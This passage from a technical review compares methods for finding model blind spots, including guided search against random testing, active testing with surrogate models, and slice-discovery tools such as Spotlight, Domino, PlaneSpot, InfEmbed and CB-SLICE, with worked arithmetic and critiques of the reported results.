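| Guided search, 100 regions, one matching the blind spot | 56 |
| Blind spot known in advance | 85 |

A short formula covers both guided searches. Let L be the number of labels left after exploration, s the region's share of the pool, q the probability that the search picks this region, p the error rate there and e the error rate elsewhere. Random testing puts a share s of its labels in the region, while the guided search puts a share q of its remaining labels there on average. Each label that moves into the region from elsewhere adds p − e errors, so the guided search finds about

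L × (q − s) × (p − e)

more errors than random testing. With the 100 narrow regions, this is 94 × 0.63 × 0.75, or about 44. With the ten broad ones, q is about 0.32, and the gain is 100 × 0.22 × 0.075, or less than 2.

Guided search therefore finds more than random testing when enough labels remain after exploration, the search identifies the bad region more often than chance would, and the model performs much worse in that region than elsewhere. These conditions are hard to meet together, because narrow regions can isolate a blind spot but use more labels in the opening round.

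The blind spot must also contain enough inputs. In a pool of 1,000 with the same percentages, the blind spot would have only ten inputs and eight errors. Random testing would still find 11.5 errors, while a search given the blind spot's location would find only 17.5.

A high total can still be misleading, because most-uncertain search may collect many low-confidence errors without ever reaching the blind spot.

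### What random testing does better

Random testing also estimates how often the model is wrong. In the worked case, the estimate from 200 random labels is correct on average, and in about 95% of tests it lies between roughly 2.5% and 9%.

A random test that finds no errors still puts a likely upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks all find correct predictions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. After 200 checks without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.5%. Showing with the same confidence that a filter misses hate speech on fewer than one page in 20,000 would require checking 60,000 random pages without finding a miss.

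This limit applies to the average over the whole pool, so it does not rule out a small blind spot. If the model in the worked case made no errors outside the blind spot, its overall error rate would be 0.8%, well below the 1.5% limit. One random test in five would then find no errors. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 375 labels.

A guided search can't by itself estimate the pool's error rate. The search with 100 regions finds errors in about 28% of its checks, almost five times the pool's true error rate. A search that finds no errors doesn't set an upper limit on that rate either, since it may have checked the wrong regions.

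UUB draws its inputs at random within each region, but the average result in each region is still biased because the search makes fewer checks where the first results are correct. Weighting the averages by region size does not remove this bias. Suppose a region has an error rate of 50%, and the search checks a second input there only if the first is an error. The observed error rate is then 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 37.5%.

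The first check in each region avoids this bias because UUB makes it regardless of the other answers. Those first checks, weighted by region size, give an unbiased estimate of the pool's error rate. A tester who wants to find blind spots and also estimate the error rate can therefore keep the first-check results separate or reserve part of the budget for random testing.

### Correcting for the choice of inputs

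Another solution is to make some inputs more likely to be chosen than others, record those probabilities, and give less weight to the likelier inputs. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to estimate a model's performance with fewer labels.

For example, suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 1,000 that look suspicious, with an error rate of 30%, and 9,000 others with an error rate of 2%. The overall rate is 4.8%. A tester spends 100 labels on each group and finds about 30 errors among the suspicious inputs and 2 among the rest, a raw rate of 16%. Each suspicious input was five times as likely to receive a label as in a uniform sample, so it gets a weight of 1/5. Each of the others was 1/1.8 times as likely, so it gets a weight of 1.8. The corrected estimate is

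(30 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.8) / 200 = 4.8%.

This estimate also varies less from one test to the next than a random test's does, so the uneven test needs about 21% fewer labels to be equally precise. But if the suspicion were wrong and both groups had an error rate of 4.8%, the weights would still keep the estimate correct on average, but the same scheme would need about 67% more labels than random testing.

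The full formula adjusts for the fact that the test never draws the same input twice. The estimate is the average of v × loss over all the labels, where the loss could be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, m is the position of this label in the sequence, and q is the probability of choosing this input at that step. A uniform choice among the remaining inputs has q = 1/(N − m + 1), so the weight is 1. If the budget covers the whole pool, M equals N and every weight is 1, as it should be.

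Ideally, the probability of choosing an input would be proportional to the audited model's loss on it. Every weighted loss would then have the same value, and a single label would give the exact answer. The losses are unknown, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a second model, called a surrogate. The more the surrogate disagrees with the audited model about an input, the more likely the test is to choose that input.

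The audited model can serve as its own surrogate, but the surrogate's predictions then never differ from the ones being tested. In one experiment, a network had been trained to recognise clothing from only 250 images, and choosing test inputs by its own uncertainty worked worse than random testing. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate there because it made different mistakes. In a larger experiment, the audited network's scores did not help identify some of its worst mistakes, while a group of similar networks detected most of them. With such groups as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter of the labels that random testing did on two simpler image datasets, and about half on a harder one.

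Active testing estimates a single average, which is a different purpose from finding blind spots, and the estimate can be fragile when blind spots exist. Suppose the surrogate shares the audited model's mistake about white dogs, so that each white dog is ten times less likely to be chosen than in a uniform sample. The estimated error rate will be too low if no white dog is among the 200 labels, but a single one, with a weight of about 10, will raise it by 5 percentage points. Testers usually run only one test, so they can't rely on these errors balancing out over many.

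### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation with large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) create the surrogate once, by putting a few labelled examples in a model's prompt. The surrogate can be much smaller than the model under test. The method still worked well when a 7-billion-parameter surrogate was used to test a model ten times larger.

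On tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, the squared error of the estimate was typically 25 to 50% lower than with random testing, and 32% lower in the median case. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so guided search would need about a third fewer labels to reach the same error. The method also estimates its own error from a single run. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true figure 88% of the time.

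In one case, active testing did badly because of wrong labels. A 70-billion-parameter surrogate led the test towards film-review sentences on which the audited model seemed to make serious errors. The researchers checked the 45 worst cases and found that 75% of the ground-truth labels were wrong. They then removed the 136 sentences with the highest losses, two-thirds of which were mislabelled, and active testing worked again.

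In any search for unknown unknowns, a correct, confident prediction with a wrong label looks exactly like a real find. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of its confident predictions and annotators are wrong 2% of the time. Of 1,000 confident predictions, about 10 will be real errors, while the annotators will wrongly mark about 20 correct predictions as errors. About two-thirds of the apparent finds will be false, so all of them need a second look before anyone reports them.

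Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the weighting method in two ways for models that write out full answers, but neither version beat random testing on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the audited model.

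Their alternative divides the questions into groups, samples at random within each group and weights the results by group size. A smaller model first answers every question ten times. Questions whose ten answers all mean the same thing form one group, and the rest are split into four groups by how much their answers vary. A classic rule from Jerzy Neyman assigns more labels to larger groups and to groups with more varied results. The true variation is unknown, so the method estimates it from how consistently the smaller model answers.

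The number of labels for each group is proportional to

group size × (√(c(1 − c)) + 0.75),

where c is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the bracket always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. No question is therefore more than 1.67 times as likely to receive a label as any other, apart from rounding. This is close to random testing, which limits both the possible benefit and the damage from a poor surrogate. The squared error fell by up to 28%, and the method saved 22.9% of the labels on average.

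### Choosing what to retest after an update

For finding failures in language models, the advantage over random choice can be larger, as it was for the search by Huang and colleagues.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding groups of tasks on which a system has become worse after an update. The paper tests the method on a program that uses a language model to repair software, with a suite of 500 real software problems. CASPER uses the old version's results and activity logs to divide the problems into slices of 5 to 19. Most problems in a slice had the same outcome, and the program worked on them in a similar way. After an update, CASPER runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by how likely the program is to have become worse on them.

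The researchers compared this ranking with a random one after two model changes and two prompt changes. They scored each ranking by the area under a curve that plots the share of worsened slices found against the share of slices inspected.

| Update | Random ranking | CASPER, one run per slice | CASPER, four runs per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model family | 0.447 | 0.481 | 0.610 |
| Same model family | 0.409 | 0.468 | 0.598 |
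| First prompt change | 0.403 | 0.540 | 0.577 |
| Second prompt change | 0.426 | 0.543 | 0.613 |

Including the tests with two and three runs per slice, CASPER scored between 7.7% and 49.5% higher than the random ranking, but these percentages probably overstate its advantage. On average, a random ranking should find 30% of the worsened slices in the first 30% of the slices it ranks, and likewise at every other point, so its area over the full range should be 0.5. The random scores in the table are all below 0.5, and the paper doesn't explain why. Compared with 0.5, CASPER has no clear advantage with one run per slice, although it still does better with four.

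For each update, the paper also reports the best of 12 versions of the method, chosen using the same data it was scored on. The choice of version mattered most for the update within one model family, where scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.52 with three runs per slice, and the worst version scored below the random ranking. The tests also used equal numbers of worsened and other slices, while the real share of worsened slices ranged from 7 in 52 to 28 in 52.

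The biggest problem is that the two rankings did not use the same number of runs. With 52 slices and four runs in each, CASPER uses 208 runs, about 42% of the suite, before it produces a ranking, while the random ranking uses none. A fairer comparison would give a random tester the same 208 runs and rank the slices by the new failures those runs revealed.

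## What representation works for images and text?

The searches described so far mostly compare photographs by pixels or small patches, and texts by the words they contain. These comparisons may miss that two photographs show the same dog in different poses, or that "good" and "not good" have opposite meanings despite sharing a word. Later methods compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes for an input so that similar inputs get similar lists.

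Which images count as similar depends on what the network has learned. In a network that has learned to classify by colour, white dogs lie close to white cats, but in one that has learned to tell breeds apart, the two lie far from each other.

### Grouping errors that are already known

Most methods that use embeddings also solve a different problem from the one Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed in 2017. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this problem slice discovery in *Domino*. Their method starts with a trained classifier and a test set in which every input has its true label, then looks for groups of inputs that share a concept people would recognise and on which the classifier does clearly worse. Lakkaraju and colleagues started without labels, and their algorithm selected which inputs to label.

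Slice discovery starts with all the test set's labels, so it doesn't need to explore, and it can use the errors themselves to help determine the regions. But it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, and it can only find kinds of error that the test set contains. Suppose a blind spot makes up one in 1,000 inputs. A test set of 2,000 will contain about two examples, too few to form a group. An unlabelled pool of a million contains about 1,000, and a guided search with 2,000 labels could find many of them if one of its regions isolates them. Domino cannot be used unchanged for this search, because its rule for assigning an input to a slice uses the input's true label.

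### Three design choices

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods by where the embedding comes from, whether the method reduces the embedding's dimensionality, and what shape the regions can have. The six include PlaneSpot, which the paper introduces, and Spotlight, from *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021).

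| Method | Source of the embedding | Reduction of dimensions | Form of the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | a network that learns to compress and rebuild images | none | linear function |
| GEORGE | the tested model | UMAP, with settings that vary by dataset | Gaussian clusters |
| Spotlight | the tested model | none | one round neighbourhood at a time |
| Barlow | an outside model trained to withstand small deliberate changes to images | none | decision tree |
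| Domino | CLIP, an outside model | PCA, to 128 numbers | Gaussian clusters |
| PlaneSpot | the tested model | scvis, to 2 numbers | Gaussian clusters |

PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most. UMAP and scvis are instead designed to keep neighbouring inputs together on a low-dimensional map. A Gaussian cluster is a cloud of points densest at its centre.

GEORGE clusters each true class separately, without using the errors. Multiaccuracy fits a linear function that predicts from an input's embedding how the loss would change if the model's prediction changed slightly. This change is largest where the model is most wrong, so high values of the function mark a problem region. The method then adjusts the model's predictions there and fits another function to what remains. Barlow's decision tree splits on one embedding value at a time, so it is poorly suited to a blind spot that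 depends on many values at once.

### Spotlight looks for a neighbourhood with high loss

Spotlight uses the numbers in the tested model's last hidden layer, just before its output. It searches for a centre μ and a narrowness τ, and gives each input i the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ × (distance from xᵢ to μ)², 0).

The search maximises the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, where kᵢ is the weight of input i and ℓᵢ is the loss on it, subject to the weights summing to at least S.

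Suppose four photographs lie at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the centre and have losses of 2, 2, 0.4 and 0.1. With τ = 0.25, their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, so the weighted average loss is 3.8/2.5 = 1.52. A narrower spotlight around the first photograph alone would have an average loss of 2, but a minimum total weight of S = 2.5 rules it out. Without this condition, the search would always end on a few of the worst errors.

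To find a second region, the method multiplies each loss by 1 − kᵢ/(largest k) and searches again. In the example, the losses fall to 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because smaller spotlights showed no clear pattern and larger ones included too much.

On a model that predicts gender from faces, five spotlights found faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it was trained only on English. By contrast, the individual reviews with the highest losses almost all had star ratings that contradicted their text. Averaging over a neighbourhood therefore helps with wrong labels, provided that they are scattered.

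This evidence is mostly qualitative, because d'Eon and colleagues looked at each group and named what its members had in common. They also report weaker results. On chest X-rays, for example, the spotlights found images with a letter "R" at the side, but these were easy to spot in a plain list of the worst errors.

High loss can also come from ambiguous images that any model would have trouble labeling, rather than from a defect in the model. One spotlight on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, showed people at work, and it was unclear whether the right label was the person, the task or an object in the scene.

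### Domino's error-aware mixture model

CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned from photographs and captions on the web to place an image close to text that describes it. Domino computes a CLIP embedding for each image and fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group, or slice, has its own average embedding and spread, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The fitting procedure maximises

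Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embedding of i | j) × P(true label of i | j)^γ × P(prediction for i | j)^γ.

The first sum runs over inputs and the second over slices. The procedure alternates between estimating how strongly each input belongs to each slice and updating the slices to match those estimates.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions matter compared with the embedding. Suppose the model labels a photograph of a white dog "cat", and the photograph's embedding is equally close to two slices of equal size. Dogs make up 90% of the first slice and 10% of the second, and the model labels 90% of each slice "cat". With γ = 0, the photograph belongs equally to both slices. With γ = 1, the first slice is (0.9 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 9 times as likely, so the photograph belongs 90% to it. With γ = 10, the ratio is about 3.5 billion. Embeddings of 128 numbers can also produce ratios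 of that size, so a large γ may be necessary for the labels to have any influence.

The formula treats the true label and the prediction as independent within a slice, so it does not directly reward errors. A slice of 50 dogs and 50 cats that the model classifies perfectly has the same likelihood as one in which it mistakes every dog for a cat and every cat for a dog. The method still works because it tends to produce slices with one type of error, such as dogs classified as cats.

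Since CLIP also embeds text, Domino can suggest a name for each slice. It takes the slice's average embedding, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the remainder. For natural images, Domino ranked the correct name first among thousands of phrases in 35 to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings with known slices in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created three types of problem:

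- a subclass that was rare in the training data
- a property that was correlated with the label
- a subclass with some wrong training labels.

Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of a proposed slice's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. This is lenient because it counts only the best match for each true slice, so the other proposed slices can be meaningless without lowering the score. It also doesn't reflect how much of the true slice the method found.

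### PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map

PlaneSpot examines one true class at a time, such as all the photographs of dogs. It takes their embeddings from the tested model and uses scvis to place each photograph on a two-dimensional map. It then rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third, the model's confidence in the true class multiplied by a constant w.

PlaneSpot fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to these points and sets the number of clusters with a standard statistical criterion. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours reasonably large clusters with high error rates. A cluster of 50 photographs with 25 errors scores 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, a cluster of 400 with 60 errors scores 9, and a cluster of five, all errors, scores 5.

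The best value of w was 0.025, so the third axis is 40 times shorter than the others. It still matters because a Gaussian cluster can be much narrower in one direction than in another. Adding the axis raised the share of blind spots found from 57% to 95% on 20 synthetic test cases used for tuning.

A flat map also lets people look for groups themselves. An earlier study had suggested that a model was bad at recognising tench, a freshwater fish, unless someone was holding it. On the map, the low-confidence photographs were mainly of tench underwater. Plumb and colleagues collected new photographs from the web, and the model recognised 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. These results support their narrower description, that the model is worse at recognising tench underwater, although with 40 photographs in each group, the gap of five between held and underwater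 tench could be due to chance.

### The model's own features or an outside model's

A model's own embedding may leave out the feature that distinguishes its errors. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. A model can do well in training by recognising the background. Its embedding would then mostly represent backgrounds, and a spotlight could not separate the two kinds of bird.

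True labels can supply some of the missing information. A model that classifies by colour places white dogs among white cats, but PlaneSpot searches only the inputs whose true label is "dog". Among these, the model's features separate white dogs from black ones, which is enough to isolate the blind spot. The problem affects Spotlight more because it searches all classes together, so its region would also contain the white cats, which have low loss.

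The experiments with Domino fit this explanation. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the mixture model and changed the embedding. On photographs, for trained classifiers, CLIP did as well as BiT, an outside model trained without captions, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 percentage points in precision-at-10. This advantage was much smaller when the errors came from a correlated property, probably because a model that relies on a property also represents it. On medical images, the model's own features did worst for rare and mislabelled subclasses. A model that only has to recognise dogs can do so without representing each breed separately, so its errors on a rare breed may be scattered across its feature space.

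For correlated properties in photographs, simply grouping the inputs by each combination of true label and prediction beat Domino's mixture model. In the cat-and-dog example, almost none of the dogs misclassified as cats would be black, so anyone with a labelled test set could find this blind spot without an embedding.

Outside models also have limits. CLIP learned from web photographs, so it may represent other kinds of image poorly. For brain recordings, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own embedding on recordings paired with doctors' reports, which few users will have. In tests on simulated classifiers, this embedding reached a precision-at-10 of 0.70, compared with 0.53 for features from a seizure classifier. On simple synthetic images, Plumb and colleagues found that replacing CLIP with the tested model's own features raised Domino's discovery rate from 0.64 to 0.80.

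Clustering sometimes misses information that the embedding contains. GEORGE's developers reported that it needed an outside embedding to find blond men, a known blind spot in a dataset of celebrity faces. Plumb and colleagues could see the blond men clearly when they plotted a tested model's own embedding with scvis.

A search that starts without labels cannot use them to make up for information missing from the model's features, so there is a stronger reason to use an outside embedding. Lakkaraju and colleagues did something similar when they took super-pixels from a network trained on other images. But the experiments with Domino and PlaneSpot gave every method a fully labelled test set, so they do not show how much CLIP would help a search that has to obtain its labels as it goes.

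### Comparing errors by their causes

Inputs that look alike can be wrong for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group test inputs by which training examples affected the model's predictions on them. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test input z would change if someone removed a training example z′ and retrained the model:

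I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each model parameter, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Two test inputs are similar if the same training examples influence them in the same way. Comparing influences from every training example would be slow, so InfEmbed compresses them into about 100 numbers per input and then clusters the inputs with k-means.

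A simplified version considers only the model's last layer and ignores H. The similarity of two inputs is then

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′,

where y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, p contains the predicted probabilities, and x contains the model's features. For a white dog labelled "cat" with a score of 0.9, the difference y − p is 0.9 for "dog" and −0.9 for "cat". For a white cat labelled correctly with the same score, it is −0.1 and 0.1. If all the animals have identical features, two white dogs have a similarity proportional to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62, while a white dog and a white cat have −0.18. The errors separate even though the model's features do not distinguish the animals at all.

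On the 1,235 settings from Domino, InfEmbed had higher precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of the nine combinations of data and problem type. For rare subclasses in photographs, InfEmbed scored 0.65 and Domino scored 0.40. The exception was brain recordings with wrong labels, where InfEmbed scored 0.81 and Domino scored 0.90.

Wang and colleagues also tried it on a text model that sorts news stories into four topics. The model made 475 errors on 7,600 stories, and nine slices contained over 90% of the errors. In one slice, the model classified 45 business stories as "world", perhaps because they named foreign countries. Another slice had 139 stories, mostly labelled "science/technology", that the model mostly classified as "business". Many were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong.

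The model's accuracy within these nine slices was only 3%, but this may understate its accuracy on similar stories, because InfEmbed uses the errors to form its groups and so tends to leave out similar stories that the model got right. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. If a method returned only the misclassified 10%, the model's accuracy on such photographs would appear to be zero. A fair estimate requires new examples selected without looking at the model's answers.

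InfEmbed can also trace a slice back to the training examples that raised its loss the most. In one ImageNet slice, the model often misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks, and the most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. This information could help repair the model, but obtaining it requires the training data and the model's parameters, whereas Domino needs only the model's predictions.

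### SpotCheck

Real photographs make it hard to count false discoveries, because a group that matches no planted blind spot may be a real blind spot that nobody knew about. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to avoid this problem. It generates images of simple shapes, and the model has to predict whether a square is present. The images vary in six to eight features, such as the colour of a circle or the texture of the background.

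They created 100 set-ups, each with one to three blind spots. A combination of five to seven features defines each blind spot, for example "small blue square with an orange circle on a grey background". They planted each blind spot by giving every matching training image the wrong label. The resulting models were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

A proposed group belongs to a true blind spot if its precision is at least 0.8:

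precision = images in both the group and the blind spot / images in the group.

A method covers a blind spot if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. The two main measures are

discovery rate = blind spots covered / all true blind spots

false discovery rate = groups that belong to no true blind spot / all groups counted.

Suppose a model has two blind spots, and the first contains 100 images. A method returns three non-overlapping groups of 50, 30 and 40 images, of which 45, 15 and 36 are in the first blind spot. The first and third groups have a precision of 0.9 and together contain 81 of the 100 images, so the method covers this blind spot. The second group has a precision of 0.5 and belongs to neither blind spot. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3.

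Allowing several groups to cover one blind spot is reasonable, because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can combine them. However, the average false discovery rate excludes every set-up in which a method found nothing, which could make the weaker methods look better than they are.

Each method received only the test images that contained squares and could propose up to ten groups. The table also includes the later tests on photographs from COCO and OpenImages, two large public collections:

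| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Every method found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had more of them. All except Spotlight also did worse on narrower blind spots, which contain fewer images. Every method had more trouble finding blind spots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

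The methods most often failed by merging several blind spots into one group, and PlaneSpot was particularly prone to this. In eight of the ten set-ups where this happened most, the blind spots were visibly separate on PlaneSpot's map, so a better clustering method could have found them.

Spotlight's discovery rate also depended on its minimum size setting. On the 20 tuning cases, the rate was 0.88 with a minimum of 1% or 2% of the data, but about 0.49 with 0.5% or 4%. The two better settings also differed in which blind spots they found, and someone auditing a real model has no list of true blind spots to help choose between them.

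Wang and colleagues later ran InfEmbed on a version of SpotCheck with fewer features. InfEmbed had a discovery rate of 0.91 and a false discovery rate of 0.15, compared with 0.85 and 0.07 for PlaneSpot. The reported uncertainty of InfEmbed's discovery rate is 0.09, which is larger than the 0.06 difference between the two discovery rates, so the result does not show that InfEmbed is better.

### Does the SpotCheck ranking carry over to photographs?

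For COCO, Plumb and colleagues trained models to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, again mislabelling the images in planted blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". The models learned all their intended blind spots in 65 of 90 set-ups. Even with both thresholds lowered from 0.8 to 0.5, the best method found fewer than half of these blind spots. The OpenImages evaluation used an even lower coverage threshold of 0.3, which may partly explain its higher figures.

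The effects of the number and breadth of blind spots were harder to separate on photographs, because models with more planted blind spots were less likely to learn the narrow ones. The researchers therefore also ran experiments that varied one factor at a time. Discovery generally fell as the number of blind spots rose, and narrow blind spots were harder for all four methods to find. Domino did better than PlaneSpot on models with a single broad blind spot but worse when there were several.

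The way the researchers planted the blind spots probably favours methods that use the tested model's embedding. A network has to learn to recognise a combination of features to be wrong on almost every image that has it and right on the others, so its embedding is likely to represent that combination. By contrast, natural blind spots often occur because a network has not learned a distinction that matters.

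Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that planted blind spots may differ from natural ones. They also tried to create blind spots by leaving the affected images out of training, much as Lakkaraju and colleagues had done with whole subgroups, but this failed in all 50 trials. Giving each affected image a 50% chance of a wrong label worked in 36 of 50 trials, and a 30% chance worked in 5 of 50. Only mislabeling every affected image worked reliably, but it also made the test less realistic. PlaneSpot's lead is therefore better evidence that its clustering works than that a model's own features are the best choice.

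### Describing inputs in words first

Another approach is to describe the inputs in words and search the descriptions. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, argue that CLIP embeddings mix many properties, so groups of nearby images often have no clear meaning. HiBug2 prompts a GPT model that can process images to suggest properties that might matter, covering the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It shows the model pairs of images to bring out differences, chooses possible values for each property, and assigns one to every image. This produces a table like those that SliceLine searches, without anyone having to prepare it by hand.

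HiBug2 then searches combinations of values much as Apriori does, with a minimum of ten images per combination. It removes a combination if the model does better on it than on the broader group it came from. According to Chen and colleagues, this is 510 times as fast as checking every combination. They found about 500 error slices for CLIP as an image classifier. They also used the method to predict error slices beyond the test images, and the accuracy of several classifiers dropped by up to 64.6% on those slices.

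The 500 slices should not count as 500 separate blind spots, because combinations overlap and the search includes no significance test.

Lists of properties also miss relationships. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not specify what hides the bicycle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, use full phrases instead, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Their method is for models that locate objects in images, and it works in three steps:

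1. A language model suggests possible causes of failure, some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of images in the dataset.
2. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how well a phrase fits.
3. A statistical check keeps the phrase only if errors become more common as the score rises.

The second step calculates the score from the model's raw outputs for "yes" and "no" as e^yes/(e^yes + e^no). For example, outputs of 2 and 0 give a score of 0.88.

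The statistical check takes scores above 0.5 and fits a line to errors against scores in each of many overlapping windows. It keeps the phrase if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This can be too easy to pass. In a window of five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94, a single error on the last one gives a slope of 20. Zhang and colleagues report slopes of around 1, so their windows were probably wider. A second version uses a rank correlation with a significance test. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, about the same as the first version's 0.77. It also remained stable after a correction for testing many phrases, so it is the safer choice.

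To test the method, three researchers defined 42 kinds of failure in more than 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. In object detection, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73 and HiBug2 had 0.63. GH-ESD proposed 102 phrases, of which 74% were relevant to a known failure, while HiBug2 proposed 3,666 combinations, of which 36% were relevant. However, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge relevance, and the same model had generated GH-ESD's phrases. They had also replaced all errors outside the defined failures with correct answers, which makes the test easier than a real audit.

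Most of the benefit came from general knowledge. GH-ESD scored 0.62 with only phrases based on general knowledge and 0.21 with only phrases based on the data. General knowledge helps with familiar difficulties, such as darkness or partly hidden objects, but may help less with a peculiarity of one training set, such as black dogs.

### Models that predict concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then chooses a label using only those predictions. An error must therefore come from a wrongly predicted concept or from the way the model combines concepts.

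CB-SLICE sets each predicted concept to present and then to absent, and measures how much the predicted label changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effects on misclassified inputs and groups those inputs by their scores for these concepts. It then describes each group by the concepts that most determine which inputs belong to it.

The test datasets had known biases. MetaShift has mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs, while MNIST-Sum asks for the sum of two handwritten digits and colours most examples of one pair red. With concept predictor and classifier trained together, the methods had these precision-at-10 scores:

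| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE had a large advantage in these tests because its concepts included the properties that defined the biases, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. Someone who already has labels for those properties could compare error rates directly. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on complete and accurate concept labels.

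Its groups also contain only errors, so they do not show how often the model fails on similar photographs. For example, the model classifies about 80% of land birds over water correctly, which a group of misclassified ones would not reveal. The explanations may still be useful. In one group of land birds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", a property much more common among water birds, so the background was not the only cause of the errors.

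Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset and measure have the same names. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect precision-at-10 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set and chose the number of slices automatically, which may explain part of the difference.

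### Trees of abilities for language models

*EvalTree* (2025) applies a similar approach to benchmarks for language models. A language model first describes the ability that each question tests, such as adding fractions. A text-embedding model converts these descriptions into numbers, and a clustering method repeatedly divides the questions into smaller groups until it reaches single questions. A language model then names each group from the descriptions of its parts. The resulting tree gives the tested model's performance at every level, for example on mathematics, then arithmetic, then fractions.

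Embedding the ability a question tests, rather than the question itself, can group a word problem about trains with one about recipes if both need the same mathematics, and separate two problems about trains that need different mathematics. But the groups are limited by the quality of the ability descriptions, and failures that depend on something else, such as a question's length, could be spread across the tree.

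Like DSP, the method forms its groups before using any information about whether the tested model's answers are right, so building the tree does not require a fully graded benchmark. If grading is expensive, a guided search could treat the branches as regions and use the first grades to choose which ones to test further.

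## How can the search reach inputs that are not in the test set?

Most of the searches described so far choose from a fixed pool, so they cannot find errors on inputs outside it. The players of Beat the Machine instead looked for pages on the open web. Later methods let people edit the inputs in a pool, search collections of millions or billions of photographs, or have a language model write new inputs.

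If a pool is a fair sample of what the model will receive, a blind spot's share of the pool shows roughly how often it will come up in use. Inputs from outside the pool, which somebody created or went looking for, don't show this. Suppose a classifier handles a million photographs a month and gets half of the photographs of a certain kind wrong. If that kind makes up 1% of the photographs, it causes 5,000 errors a month. If it is one photograph in a million, it causes one error every two months. A tester who created 20 such photographs would see about ten errors in either case.

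### Editing inputs to contradict a rule

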